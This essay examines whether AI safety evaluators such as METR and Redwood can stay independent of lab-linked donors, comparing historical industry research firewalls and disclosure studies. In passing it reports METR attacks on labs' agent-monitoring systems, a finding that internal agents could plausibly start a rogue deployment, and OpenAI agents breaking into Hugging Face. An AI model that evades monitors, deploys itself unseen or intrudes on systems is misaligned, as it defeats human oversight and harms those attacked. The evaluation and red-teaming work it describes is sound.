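Redwood Research, which works on ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Nobody has found a grant of this kind for METR. Redwood was also one of the two outside groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is therefore "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding increasingly depends on how much frontier AI companies are worth.

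This is a plausible forecast, because Alexander Berger expects much of philanthropy's new money to come from Anthropic and OpenAI. It describes the $36 million less well, because in late 2025 the Anthropic stake was still a very small part of the money Moskovitz and Tuna had available to give.

The couple own shares in Anthropic and none in OpenAI, so a harsh report on OpenAI would have cost them nothing directly and might have helped a company they partly own. Redwood's funding could therefore bias it towards being too harsh on OpenAI, and too lenient on Anthropic if it ever investigates that company.

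### How much would a fall in the shares cost?

If a donor's grants rise and fall in proportion to the donor's assets, an evaluator's exposure is easy to calculate:

fall in budget = donor's share of the budget × lab stock's share of the donor's assets × fall in the stock

An evaluator might get half its budget from one foundation that holds 40% of its assets in lab stock. If the stock halves, the foundation loses 20% of its assets and cuts its grants by 20%, so the evaluator loses 10% of its budget. If that half of the budget came from donors who own only lab stock, the evaluator would lose 25%. The table also includes a foundation with 3% in lab stock, close to the couple's position in late 2025, and a much smaller fall in the stock price.

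| Source of half the budget | Budget lost if the stock falls 50% | Budget lost if the stock falls 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation with 3% in lab stock | 0.75% | 0.08% |
| Foundation with 40% in lab stock | 10% | 1% |
| Donors with only lab stock | 25% | 2.5% |

The small fall in the share price matters for the charge that METR can't afford to criticise Anthropic, because the most an evaluator can do is publish a report that moves the price somewhat. A 5% drop would be a strong reaction to one report on a company worth more than a trillion dollars. An evaluator with a $20 million budget and a foundation in the middle row would lose about $200,000 from that drop. If the foundation took offence and stopped giving, the evaluator would lose $10 million, or fifty times as much. The main financial pressure on an evaluator is therefore the risk that a donor will react badly to a critical report,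 which can happen even if the donor owns no shares.

The exception would be a report that led a government to block a release or restrict the whole industry. That could move the price a great deal, and it is also the report the public would most need.

Bass was thinking more about growth than about losses. If the couple's stake did rise from $500 million to $7.7 billion while the rest of their wealth stayed at about $20 billion, they would have had about a third more to give. A group that depended entirely on them could reasonably hope for its budget to grow by as much. This gives its staff a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, although very little they publish would affect whether it does.

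The calculation also leaves out timing. Many foundations base their spending on their average assets over several years, which would reduce the first year's cut. But lab shares would probably fall most after a serious accident, so an evaluator with donors like those in the bottom row might have to lay people off just when governments and the public most wanted evaluators to investigate.

METR's savings are probably better protection than its donors' choice of investments. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026. It has since raised $71 million, nearly five times the combined amount. Protos converted the $71 million into $142 million a year, but that treats one successful fundraising round as steady income, and donors may have promised the money over several years. METR has also taken on more ambitious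 projects since the report. Still, if donors keep their promises, METR could probably anger one or two of them and carry on, unless one of them supplied most of the money.

### Does lab money pay for alarm?

In the fourth and fifth steps, Bass thinks lab-linked money produces fear, because fear makes the models sound powerful and prepares the public for regulation that would favour Anthropic. Most people who distrust such money expect it to produce reassurance instead.

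His example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI. In this case, the grant records support him. Protos found two grants from Coefficient Giving to Tarbell, totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell denies that donors control its reporting. It publishes Transformer, which printed Holly Elmore's accusation that Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests, so the funding doesn't stop its journalists from publishing criticism of their main funder.

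Bass expects METR to go easy on Anthropic and Tarbell to frighten people about AI, and these two charges can be reconciled. Both could benefit an Anthropic shareholder if the public concluded that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the company to trust with it. This version is more precise than "lab money buys alarm", and it is testable. If it is right, work by people with such donors should be harsher about AI in general, and about Anthropic's rivals, than about Anthropic. Without a prediction of this kind, every finding would confirm the theory, because alarming findings would count as marketing and reassuring ones as protection for the shares.

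There are reasons to doubt even the precise version. Public fear of AI can hurt a lab's shareholders by leading to sweeping regulation, a risk Anthropic has warned investors about. Grants to Tarbell up to 2025 came from donors who still had almost all their wealth outside Anthropic, so if growing Anthropic wealth does amplify alarm, most of the effect is yet to come. Events such as the attack on Hugging Face also clearly caused some of the alarm in 2026. To show that money had added to it, someone would have to compare reporters whom Tarbell supports with reporters at similar outlets whom it doesn't.

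A simpler explanation for any lean towards alarm is that evaluators benefit when people take AI risk seriously, because otherwise nobody would pay for evaluations. This is also a conflict of interest, but METR would have it even if none of its donors' wealth came from lab shares.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks and found "a number of" new vulnerabilities. METR's summaries of the two are almost interchangeable, whereas if the precise version of Bass's theory were right, Anthropic should have come off better. A proper comparison, though, would need to weigh how serious the flaws were.

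These reports embarrassed Anthropic less than they might have, because a company that lets someone attack its defences expects them to find flaws, which it can then fix.

METR's Frontier Risk Report was less convenient for the labs. For this pilot study, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running on its own without any human knowing. Anyone who wanted to regulate what labs do with models before release could cite that conclusion. METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing just before release is inadequate because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

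The companies could ask for redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report says that, apart from what it notes, no company's redactions removed anything important to the conclusions. That assurance is useful, but readers have to trust METR that it is true.

The finding covers four companies, so it doesn't put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals. A much harder test would be a conclusion that Anthropic alone had got something important wrong, for example that it shouldn't have released a particular model. METR's summaries of its work since 2023 include no such conclusion. Either Anthropic has not yet given METR grounds for one, or METR has been too gentle, and the list of publications is equally consistent with both. METR has published something a lab would dislike, but Bass's supporters can fairly say that it has yet to face the harder test in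 public.

### Who may review Anthropic?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR also published five reviews of Anthropic's own accounts of its risks. The reviews covered possible sabotage of the company's work by models, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and research that AI systems carry out themselves.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, calls for outside experts without major conflicts of interest to review the company's risk reports in some circumstances. Karnofsky saw a difficulty with this, because Anthropic's employees could become donors to the organisations that might serve as reviewers. Few organisations in the field have the necessary skill, and many of them will want money from those employees.

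The answer depends largely on what counts as a major conflict of interest. A fee from Anthropic for a favourable review obviously would count, but the unrestricted gifts Transluce received from Anthropic employees are harder to classify. A strict reader would rule Transluce out as a reviewer of Anthropic, while a lenient one would point out that no single donor could demand anything. METR avoids this argument by banning gifts from lab employees, but the ban also means refusing what may soon be the largest new source of money in the field.

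The reviewer depends on Anthropic for access even if no donor is connected to the company. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that Anthropic had put Amodei's proposal into practice with METR. Protos reported that the agreement runs for eight weeks and includes access to employees and internal transcripts.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. The second point seems right, and it would hold regardless of how METR was funded. Anthropic could decline to renew an eight-week agreement after a critical report, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor.

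## Which firewalls between industry money and research have worked?

A lab that can decline to renew an evaluator's access keeps some power over the evaluator, however carefully they word their agreement. Funders in other industries have had similar power, and since the 1950s some have set up arrangements meant to limit it. Of five well-known attempts, two seem to have worked and three failed.

| Arrangement | Who chose the topics? | Who chose the grantees? | Who controlled publication? | Could the funder stop paying? | What happened when a result hurt the funder? |
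|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | The institute, after consulting its sponsors | A committee of outside scientists | The institute, which publishes every result | Yes, every five years | Vehicle makers kept paying |
| Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative | Its board, within themes BP had agreed | Its board, half of it appointed by BP | The researchers | BP had committed ten years of money | The program carried on |
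| Council for Tobacco Research | The council and company lawyers | A scientific board, but lawyers for special projects | Usually the researchers | Yes | One researcher said the council threatened his funding |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | The foundation, within a mission that suited its funder | The foundation | On paper, the foundation and its grantees | Yes, until a final payment in 2023 | No clear case |
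| US government alcohol trial | Officials and scientists who were courting drinks companies | Officials, in a biased competition | Nobody, as there were no results | Yes, and one company withdrew | The government stopped the trial first |

All five involved respected scientists and some promise of independence, so neither of those can explain why two did better.

### Two funders who disagreed

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies what air pollution does to people. Under the Clean Air Act of 1977, American vehicle makers had to test whether their vehicles' emissions were harmful. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't trust each other's science. Daniel Greenbaum, the institute's longtime president, described the result as "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). The head of the EPA and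 the companies' chief executives decided to pay for the institute together, and it opened in 1980.

*Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (2012), Greenbaum's testimony to Congress, explains the institute's structure. The agency and the companies must both accept the board's members, none of whom may currently work for a sponsor. The board appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. The research committee runs open competitions and picks the studies. The review committee has no involvement in a study until it is finished. It can then demand the underlying data, and it writes a commentary that the institute publishes with the results. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must give the institute a full report of every analysis they ran. A similar reporting rule would have exposed the missing antidepressant trials that Erick Turner found.

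Sponsors have a say in the research topics. The institute consults them on a research plan every five years, when they also decide whether to renew their funding. Committee members can't be sponsors' employees, but they may have taken industry money for earlier research. Greenbaum thought that excluding everyone with such a history would put the selection of scientists in a "strait jacket" and lose some of the best experts.

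The institute's best-known test concerned two studies by other researchers. In 1993 a Harvard team reported on 8,111 adults followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a 17% gap in death rates between the cities with the most and the least fine-particle pollution. The EPA relied on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry and members of Congress attacked the studies, and some critics demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised participants they would keep confidential.

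Harvard and the cancer society asked the institute to arrange an independent check, which it describes in the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000). It worked like this:

1. The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
2. An advisory group of scientists and interested parties suggested questions early on.
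3. Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations.
4. The team then tried other statistical models and added factors that the first researchers had left out.
5. A separate panel reviewed everything before publication.

Krewski's team got 28% for the Harvard study, which had reported 26%, and 18% for the cancer society study, which had reported 17%. Most of the alternative models made little difference. However, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened in the larger study when the team adjusted for sulphur dioxide or for changes in a city's population, and it was stronger among people who hadn't finished high school. The reviewers added that no single study of this kind can establish cause. The reanalysis therefore documented some real grounds for the critics' doubts, but it upheld the main findings behind the new limits.

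This result was unwelcome to companies that had hoped to discredit the limits. The opposite result would have embarrassed the EPA, the institute's other main funder. Joint funding makes it hard for the institute to please all its funders by favoring one side, though each still has an interest in the answer.

Vehicle makers may not have been the companies with the most to lose. Burning coal and oil also produces fine particles, and Inside Climate News attributed the campaign against the studies to groups allied with the fossil-fuel and tobacco industries. The reanalysis probably tested the vehicle makers' patience less than a study of diesel exhaust alone would have.

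Vehicle and engine makers kept funding the Health Effects Institute (HEI). In 2000, 28 of them supplied about half its money. If they split that half equally, each paid less than 2% of the budget, so one angry company could have done little damage by leaving. *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists 19 makers as sponsors.

A firewall that depends on two opposed funders gets weaker if either loses interest, and the government has been the less steady of the two. The EPA's grants for the air-pollution program fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the next year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Counting only those two sources, the agency's share fell from 45% to 30%. (It also paid the institute $5.1 million that year for separate research on oil and gas.) The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) lists an award of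 $25 million for 2015 to 2020, but the agency's latest five-year award is worth $15 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal grants.

### A fixed sum from one company

BP funded research on its own oil spill without an opponent sharing the cost. In May 2010, about a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, the company promised $500 million over ten years for what became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. BP's chief scientist had telephoned Rita Colwell, a former head of the US National Science Foundation, who assembled scientists to run it. According to *From Disaster to Understanding*, a history by people involved in the initiative, its central premise was that neither BP nor the governors of the Gulf states would influence which research got money or what the researchers published.

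*Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative*, a conference summary of the first three years, records that the initiative's board had twenty researchers, ten appointed by BP and ten by the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a nonprofit. Under the initiative's *Master Research Agreement*, which BP signed with the alliance in March 2011, the board decided independently of BP what to fund, and scientific peers reviewed the applications. But BP kept the right to approve changes to the general research themes, and it shared control of the wording of calls for proposals with the alliance. That could have let BP keep an awkward question out of a call, possibly without anyone outside noticing.

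Some of the grantees' results were unfavorable to BP. The company had used large amounts of chemical dispersant to break up the oil. In 2015 Sara Kleindienst, Samantha Joye and their colleagues, whose work the initiative helped fund, reported that dispersants can suppress the microbes that naturally consume oil. The initiative kept running until 2020, as planned. This is weaker evidence than the Health Effects Institute's, because it concerns one result among many, and the damage to BP was small compared with the tens of billions of dollars it was already paying for the spill.

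BP could still put pressure on scientists by other means. In 2012 it used a subpoena to get more than 3,000 emails from two researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had estimated how fast the well was leaking. They had done that work for the government, without the initiative's money, so the firewall did not apply to them. Other scientists studying the spill may well have become more careful about what they wrote in emails.

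The US government used money from the same disaster to fund research more independently of the companies. Prosecutors settled criminal cases against the companies involved, and $500 million of the settlements went into a 30-year endowment for research at the National Academies, according to the National Academies' *Who We Are*. Because the endowment already holds its money, no company can threaten to withhold the next payment.

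### A scientific board and a separate channel for lawyers

The Council for Tobacco Research had a scientific board and would have looked much like BP's initiative to an outsider. It assured grantees of "complete scientific freedom", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*, a critical wiki article. The promise was partly true, because the companies had little reason to interfere with the board as long as it approved harmless biology.

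The tobacco companies had a separate channel for research they cared about more. In proposed findings for its lawsuit against them, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) argued that lawyers recommended which "special projects" to approve, that the companies approved their recommendations, and that a committee of company lawyers received reports on the work. These were one side's claims, but the department won the case in 2006.

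Special projects were useful because they carried the council's name without going through its board. Suppose a company lawyer wants an expert witness who doubts that smoking caused a plaintiff's illness, so she arranges a special project for a scientist who already holds that view. He can later tell a jury, accurately, that the Council for Tobacco Research supported his work, and the jury may assume that the board picked him. That assumption helps the lawyer more if the board is well respected.

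The council's ordinary research wasn't always safe from interference either. In the early 1970s it paid Freddy Homburger, a researcher in Massachusetts, to expose hamsters to cigarette smoke. Years later, he said that the council had changed his grant to a contract partway through so that it could control publication. When some of the hamsters developed cancer of the larynx, he said, council officials pressed him not to use the word "cancer" and warned that he would never get any more money. This is his own account, but it describes the threat that a firewall is supposed to prevent.

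American states and courts eventually decided that the arrangement could not be fixed. The settlement that closed the council also dissolved two other tobacco bodies, and the 2006 verdict banned American companies from recreating them in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a study of tobacco companies at scientific events.

### A company's money that others refused

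In 2017 the cigarette company Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation said that it "operated free from the control or influence of any third party", according to *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, a research site that monitors the tobacco industry. The foundation's tax returns up to 2023 showed no source of funding other than Philip Morris, which cut its remaining payments in 2020.

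Even a grantee with complete freedom over methods and publication could have been useful to Philip Morris. The foundation wanted to end smoking partly by moving smokers to other nicotine products, which the company also sold. That may be good for smokers' health, and some public-health researchers with no industry money support this approach. But by adopting that mission, the foundation had already made the most important choice about what to study, in a way that suited the company.

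Much of the health profession refused to work with the foundation. Within weeks, the World Health Organization told governments not to work with it and urged others to do the same. In January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health said they would not take its money. The boycott probably also skewed the foundation's pool of researchers in the company's favour, because those who distrusted the tobacco industry stayed away.

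The foundation later became much more financially independent. In October 2023 it announced the end of the pledge. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment*, Philip Morris made a final payment of $122.5 million, enough to fund the foundation at its existing level until 2029. Critics put the payment at $140 million, perhaps because they include an earlier one. According to Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Unveils New Name, Logo and Website* (2024), Clifford Douglas, who became chief executive at the same time, liked to say that he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away". In May 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking.

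Richardson (2024) wrote in *Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts*, for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, that the foundation's work remained fully aligned with Philip Morris's interests. The cancer organisation UICC went further in *Philip Morris-funded foundation changes name but maintains pro-tobacco agenda* (2024), saying the company was still giving the foundation substantial funding. That seems wrong, or at least badly worded, because Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking* describes an organisation funded mostly by investments built up from the earlier payments.

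Douglas has a reasonable case, since Philip Morris can no longer punish a result it dislikes by stopping its payments. By that measure, his foundation may now be more independent than many groups with uncontroversial donors. But the company's money paid for the years in which the foundation chose its mission, staff and first grantees, and a final payment doesn't undo those choices. The money will also run out. If other donors still won't support the foundation in 2029, only tobacco companies may be willing to, and its staff can presumably foresee that.

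### Officials who courted the funder

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, should have been a good firewall between alcohol companies' money and research. The companies paid a separate foundation, which passed the money on, and the NIH ran the competition for the grant. MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018) reported a plan to follow more than 7,000 people for years at a cost of around $100 million. Half would abstain from alcohol and half would have about one drink a day. Healio (2018) listed Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard among the funders, and *Major Alcohol Study Cancelled for Conflict of Interest*, a doctor's blog post, put the industry's share at $67.7 million.

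Staff at the NIH's alcohol institute had sought this money. Medical Brief reported that in 2014 scientists proposing the study told drinks executives it was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". Officials, company representatives and outside researchers, including the scientist who later led the trial, exchanged emails before the foundation was involved and before the NIH invited applications. The Hospitalist quoted a working group as saying that these exchanges looked like an attempt to persuade the industry to pay. An NIH investigation also found that agency staff had skewed the review of applications to favour particular scientists, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*.

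The working group doubted that the trial could properly address other effects of moderate drinking, such as cancer. Even an honest trial could have this problem. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 350 of the 3,500 abstainers have a heart attack or stroke during the trial, and a daily drink cuts that by a fifth, to 280. The difference of 70 is nearly three times the typical chance variation of about 25, so researchers would probably detect it. Now suppose 70 abstainers develop a cancer linked to alcohol, and a daily drink raises that by a tenth, to 77. The difference of 7 is well within the typical chance variation of about 12, so the trial would probably find the benefit and miss the harm.

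The New York Times reported the contacts with industry in March 2018, and Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its support on 9 June. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, stopped the trial six days later, after the NIH had spent $11.8 million of the companies' money. He doubted that the results would be credible enough to influence anyone. Because the trial was stopped, nobody knows what it would have found or whether its researchers would have reported it fairly.

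The firewall was designed to stop companies from pressuring researchers. It did little to help when researchers and officials approached the companies first, with a good idea of what the companies wanted to hear.

### Is it enough to tell people?

Newspaper readers could have known by 2017 that drinks companies were paying for the trial. They couldn't have known about the sales pitch, or judged from the companies' names alone how much to discount the results. Still, nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency*.

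Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. One person guessed how much a jar was worth after a brief look from a distance, with advice from someone who had seen it up close. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess. Some advisers were also paid for the guesser's accuracy, but others earned more if the guess was high, and only some guessers knew this.

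Guessers who knew of the conflict did discount the advice, but not by enough. Their advisers also exaggerated more than advisers whose conflict stayed secret. Here is how disclosure can leave people worse off, with invented figures for a jar that holds $20:

| | Adviser says | Guesser takes off | Final guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict kept secret | $24 | $1 | $23 | $3 |
| Conflict disclosed | $28 | $3 | $25 | $5 |

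Cain and colleagues offered two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser may feel that warning the guesser gives him permission to be less careful, which psychologists call moral licensing. He may also expect the guesser to discount his figure, and raise it to compensate. Cain and colleagues examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

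Other laboratory experiments found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker argued in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust* (2020) that many of these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. A reader who learns that a drug company paid for a trial has no such clue. The researchers may be sincere, and any bias may lie in the choice of what to compare the drug with.

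Reading research differs from guessing the value of a jar, however. The guesser has one adviser and a few seconds. A regulator can compare dozens of studies and check whether those with industry money reach different conclusions, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking, but only if someone has recorded who paid for each. Disclosure is probably more useful to people who study a whole field than to someone reading a single paper. It doesn't protect the researcher, because a funder who dislikes a study can still refuse to pay for the next one.

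### What the two successes had in common

The Health Effects Institute and BP's initiative shared four features that the failures lacked, in whole or in part:

1. **The funder couldn't easily punish a result.** Each vehicle maker supplied a small part of the institute's budget, next to a regulator with different interests. BP had committed its money for ten years. Tobacco companies could stop supporting their council at any time, and Philip Morris could reduce its payments until 2023.
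2. **One competition covered all the grants.** Scientists outside the company picked the projects, and the company had no separate channel under the same name. The tobacco lawyers had one, and the alcohol trial's competition favoured people who had already met the funders.
3. **Researchers could publish what they found.** The institute went further and required them to report everything. On paper the tobacco council and Philip Morris's foundation offered similar freedom, so a promise on this point is worth little without the first two features.
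4. **Somebody other than the funder had demanded the research.** Congress had told vehicle makers to test their emissions, and BP faced a furious public and a government investigation. The tobacco companies started their two bodies themselves, and the alcohol trial began with a sales pitch.

Some of these features deserve more confidence than others. Philip Morris's foundation has had the first, secure funding, since 2023, but its critics trust it no more than they did before. They may be judging it by its history, or secure funding may not make up for a mission that suits the donor. BP's initiative shows that a funder can appoint half a board without obvious harm, although the other half came from an organisation with its own reasons for wanting to know what the oil had done.

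Five cases can't establish which features matter. If a coin toss decided whether each arrangement had some irrelevant feature, that feature would match the two successes and three failures perfectly once in 32 tries. With twenty such features, there would be nearly an even chance that at least one matched perfectly. These five cases are also famous, and there may be many lesser-known arrangements that had all four features and failed, or had none and worked well.

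Judgments that these firewalls worked rely heavily on insiders' accounts. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review of the Health Effects Institute by Congress's auditors, dates from when the institute had completed only 4 of its 49 projects. Much of the public information about BP's initiative comes from BP or the people who ran it. The institute has the stronger claim to success because its reanalysis went against an industry that provided half its funding, and vehicle makers still fund it 25 years later.

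## Should safety researchers take the money, and on what terms?

AI has nothing like the Health Effects Institute, so a safety group that gets a funding offer from a lab or its shareholders usually has to set its own terms. It can refuse the money, accept it with safeguards, or accept it without them.

### Refusing

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the companies behind it, has taken no money since mid-2022 from corporate donors, including the technology companies it wants to hold accountable. Foundations fund it, generally with broad support rather than grants for particular projects.

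The main argument for such a rule is that a watchdog has little to offer except its credibility. Someone who reads that a model is safe usually can't check, so she has to consider how likely the evaluator was to say so even if the model were unsafe. Suppose she starts out thinking the model has a 50% chance of being safe. She believes an evaluator with no ties to the lab would pass 90% of safe models and, by mistake, 20% of unsafe ones. A favourable report should then raise her confidence to about 82%. If she suspects that an evaluator funded by the lab's shareholders would pass 60% of unsafe models, the same report should raise it only to 60%. The funded evaluator may be just as strict, but she has no way to tell.

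Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic and decided to accept his equity for the time being, conceded part of this. He worried more about bias itself, but he thought it could also be valuable for the world to see that someone had no bias. *The case for independent AI safety funding* adds that outside researchers may be more comfortable disagreeing with the labs or pointing out irresponsible conduct.

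AI Now's rule covers only corporate donors, so its wording would still allow a grant from a foundation that holds lab equity. The rule is also easier for a policy institute to follow than for an evaluator. AI Now lists about twenty staff, fellows and advisers, who can do most of their work without vast computing power or an unreleased model. METR, an evaluator, also refuses lab money but still needs the labs' models.

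People who oppose refusing lab-linked money argue that every funder steers research. Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, gives the example of the Mellon Foundation, which dominates American humanities funding and decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He cites a report in The Atlantic that academics had twisted their research to fit that priority. (Kumar discloses that the John Templeton Foundation helped fund his essay.) Governments also steer research. The UK AI Security Institute set the scope of the Alignment Project, and it normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. A group that replaced a shareholder's unrestricted gift with one of these grants would have less freedom from month to month.

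This is a good reason to doubt that refusing lab money is enough to make a group independent, but it doesn't show that all funders are equally risky. Mellon may want a certain kind of scholarship, but it has no model to sell that an evaluator might find unsafe. A group that refuses lab-linked money at least avoids the funders with the most to lose from its findings.

### Accepting with safeguards

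Many research groups take a middle position. Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023), for example, describes how the institute judges each possible donor against written criteria, refuses anonymous donations, and publishes a list of gifts over $10,000 along with its tax forms and audited accounts.

Philosophers began a similar argument in July 2026, when Cailin O'Connor, who had worked on the model of the propagandist, and Craig Callender released an open letter about industry ties in their field. *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026) calls for journals to require disclosure. In the discussion that followed, Callender said they were asking for "transparency, not disassociation", although he personally favoured breaking ties in special cases such as tobacco and public health. He also mentioned the University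 of California's intermediate rule, which lets researchers accept tobacco money but requires a special review.

Victor Kumar asked Callender why he didn't also want disassociation from AI companies, unless he thought they did less harm than tobacco. One possible answer is that labs, unlike cigarette companies, need some safety research to be right.

The practical case for accepting the money is that someone else will get it otherwise. Suppose a donor plans to divide $10 million equally among ten groups, five strict with the labs and five lenient. If the strict groups refuse, the lenient ones get $2 million each instead of $1 million. The strict groups have protected their reputations, but the field now leans further towards the labs. The strict groups also have few other sources of funding.

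This argument is sound for one group deciding alone, but much weaker for all the strict groups together. If regulators or insurers would trust only those five, the donor couldn't get the same credibility elsewhere, and the five could insist on good terms. But each is tempted to accept worse terms before the others do. *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related worry that charities all pitching directly to Anthropic's staff may become less honest in order to raise more. Groups could avoid some of this by publishing common terms before most of the shares can be sold.

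### Accepting freely

Hardly anyone argues in public for taking the money with no safeguards, but some of the arguments for doing so are common. People who work at a lab have seen what its models can do and may understand the danger better than a foundation's staff. They may also give faster. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds, as saying that "people working in AI see the impact AI is having already". Nash has a commercial reason to welcome such donors. Safeguards also take up time that a small group could spend on research.

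Kumar supports disclosure but otherwise comes fairly close to this position. He thinks philosophers are so hostile to AI that a few enthusiasts with industry money make the field more balanced, and he attributes the hostility partly to critical papers being easier to publish. Callender answered that biased work can do harm even when it is rare. Public and nonprofit sources provided most of the funding for the discovery that smoking causes lung cancer, yet tobacco companies still made great use of the research they had paid for.

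A donor who understands the risk may still not know which research would reduce it or who would do that research well. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, warned Anthropic about the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who thought their professional expertise would make them wise philanthropists. Lab employees may also not look hard for evidence that they were wrong to build the technology.

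Easy money can also lower standards without any donor wanting it to. Before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was a major funder of effective altruism. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, which gives one person's impressions, recalls that a project could then get funding if its founder "had a pulse and sounded like an EA" (an effective altruist). It also describes a sense that standards are slipping in the same way now that Anthropic's money is expected. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried's grantees lost money they had been promised, and some faced demands to return what they had received. Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, told Transformer that this wouldn't happen with gifts of Anthropic equity, because employees earned it legitimately. That seems right about the legal risk, but legitimately earned money could still lower standards.

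### What each safeguard protects

The table judges seven safeguards by the four abilities that make up independence. The verdicts assume a competent version of each one.

| Safeguard | Choosing the question | Doing the work | Publishing | Surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | No | Slightly, by exposing bad contracts | No |
| Recusal of grant staff | Partly | No | No | Partly |
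| Cap on each donor's share | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, if donors' wealth is unrelated |
| Pooled fund with outside selection | Partly | Partly, if it supplies computing power | Depends on the grant agreement | Partly |
| Irrevocable endowment | Depends on its stated purpose | No | Depends on the grant agreement | Yes for the endowment, not for each grantee |
| Sale of lab stock | No | No | No | Only against a fall in the price |
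| Compulsory levy | Depends on the public body | Yes, if the law also requires access | Yes, if the law says so | Against the labs, but not against the government |

Only the levy could make an unwilling lab give an evaluator access, and only if the law required access as well as payment. A group could adopt every other safeguard and still be unable to test an unreleased model.

O'Connor and Callender call for researchers to disclose more than their grants. The extract from their letter in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) also covers investments, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. A similar rule in AI safety would cover free tokens and shared houses, which rules about donations miss. About 170 people had signed the letter when O'Connor and Callender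 published their explanation, and an editor said that *The Journal of Philosophy* would consider the proposal.

Some philosophers thought the letter went too far. Kumar objected to the clause on personal relationships and to making authors disclose retroactively. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, doubted he could work out who had sponsored all his conference trips in the last 20 years. He suggested starting with whatever the law or a field's customs already require. Callender replied that it would be worth knowing about lavish conferences in Hawaii open only to people who had never called for AI regulation.

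If every AI safety paper carried such a statement, people could compare researchers who have lab-linked money with those who don't. The statements would not protect the researchers themselves.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list financial interests and relationships that may overlap with their grants, including partners, close friends and former employers. They must update the list at least once a year. The legal team can tell other approvers about a conflict, ask for an independent reviewer, or take the staff member off the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

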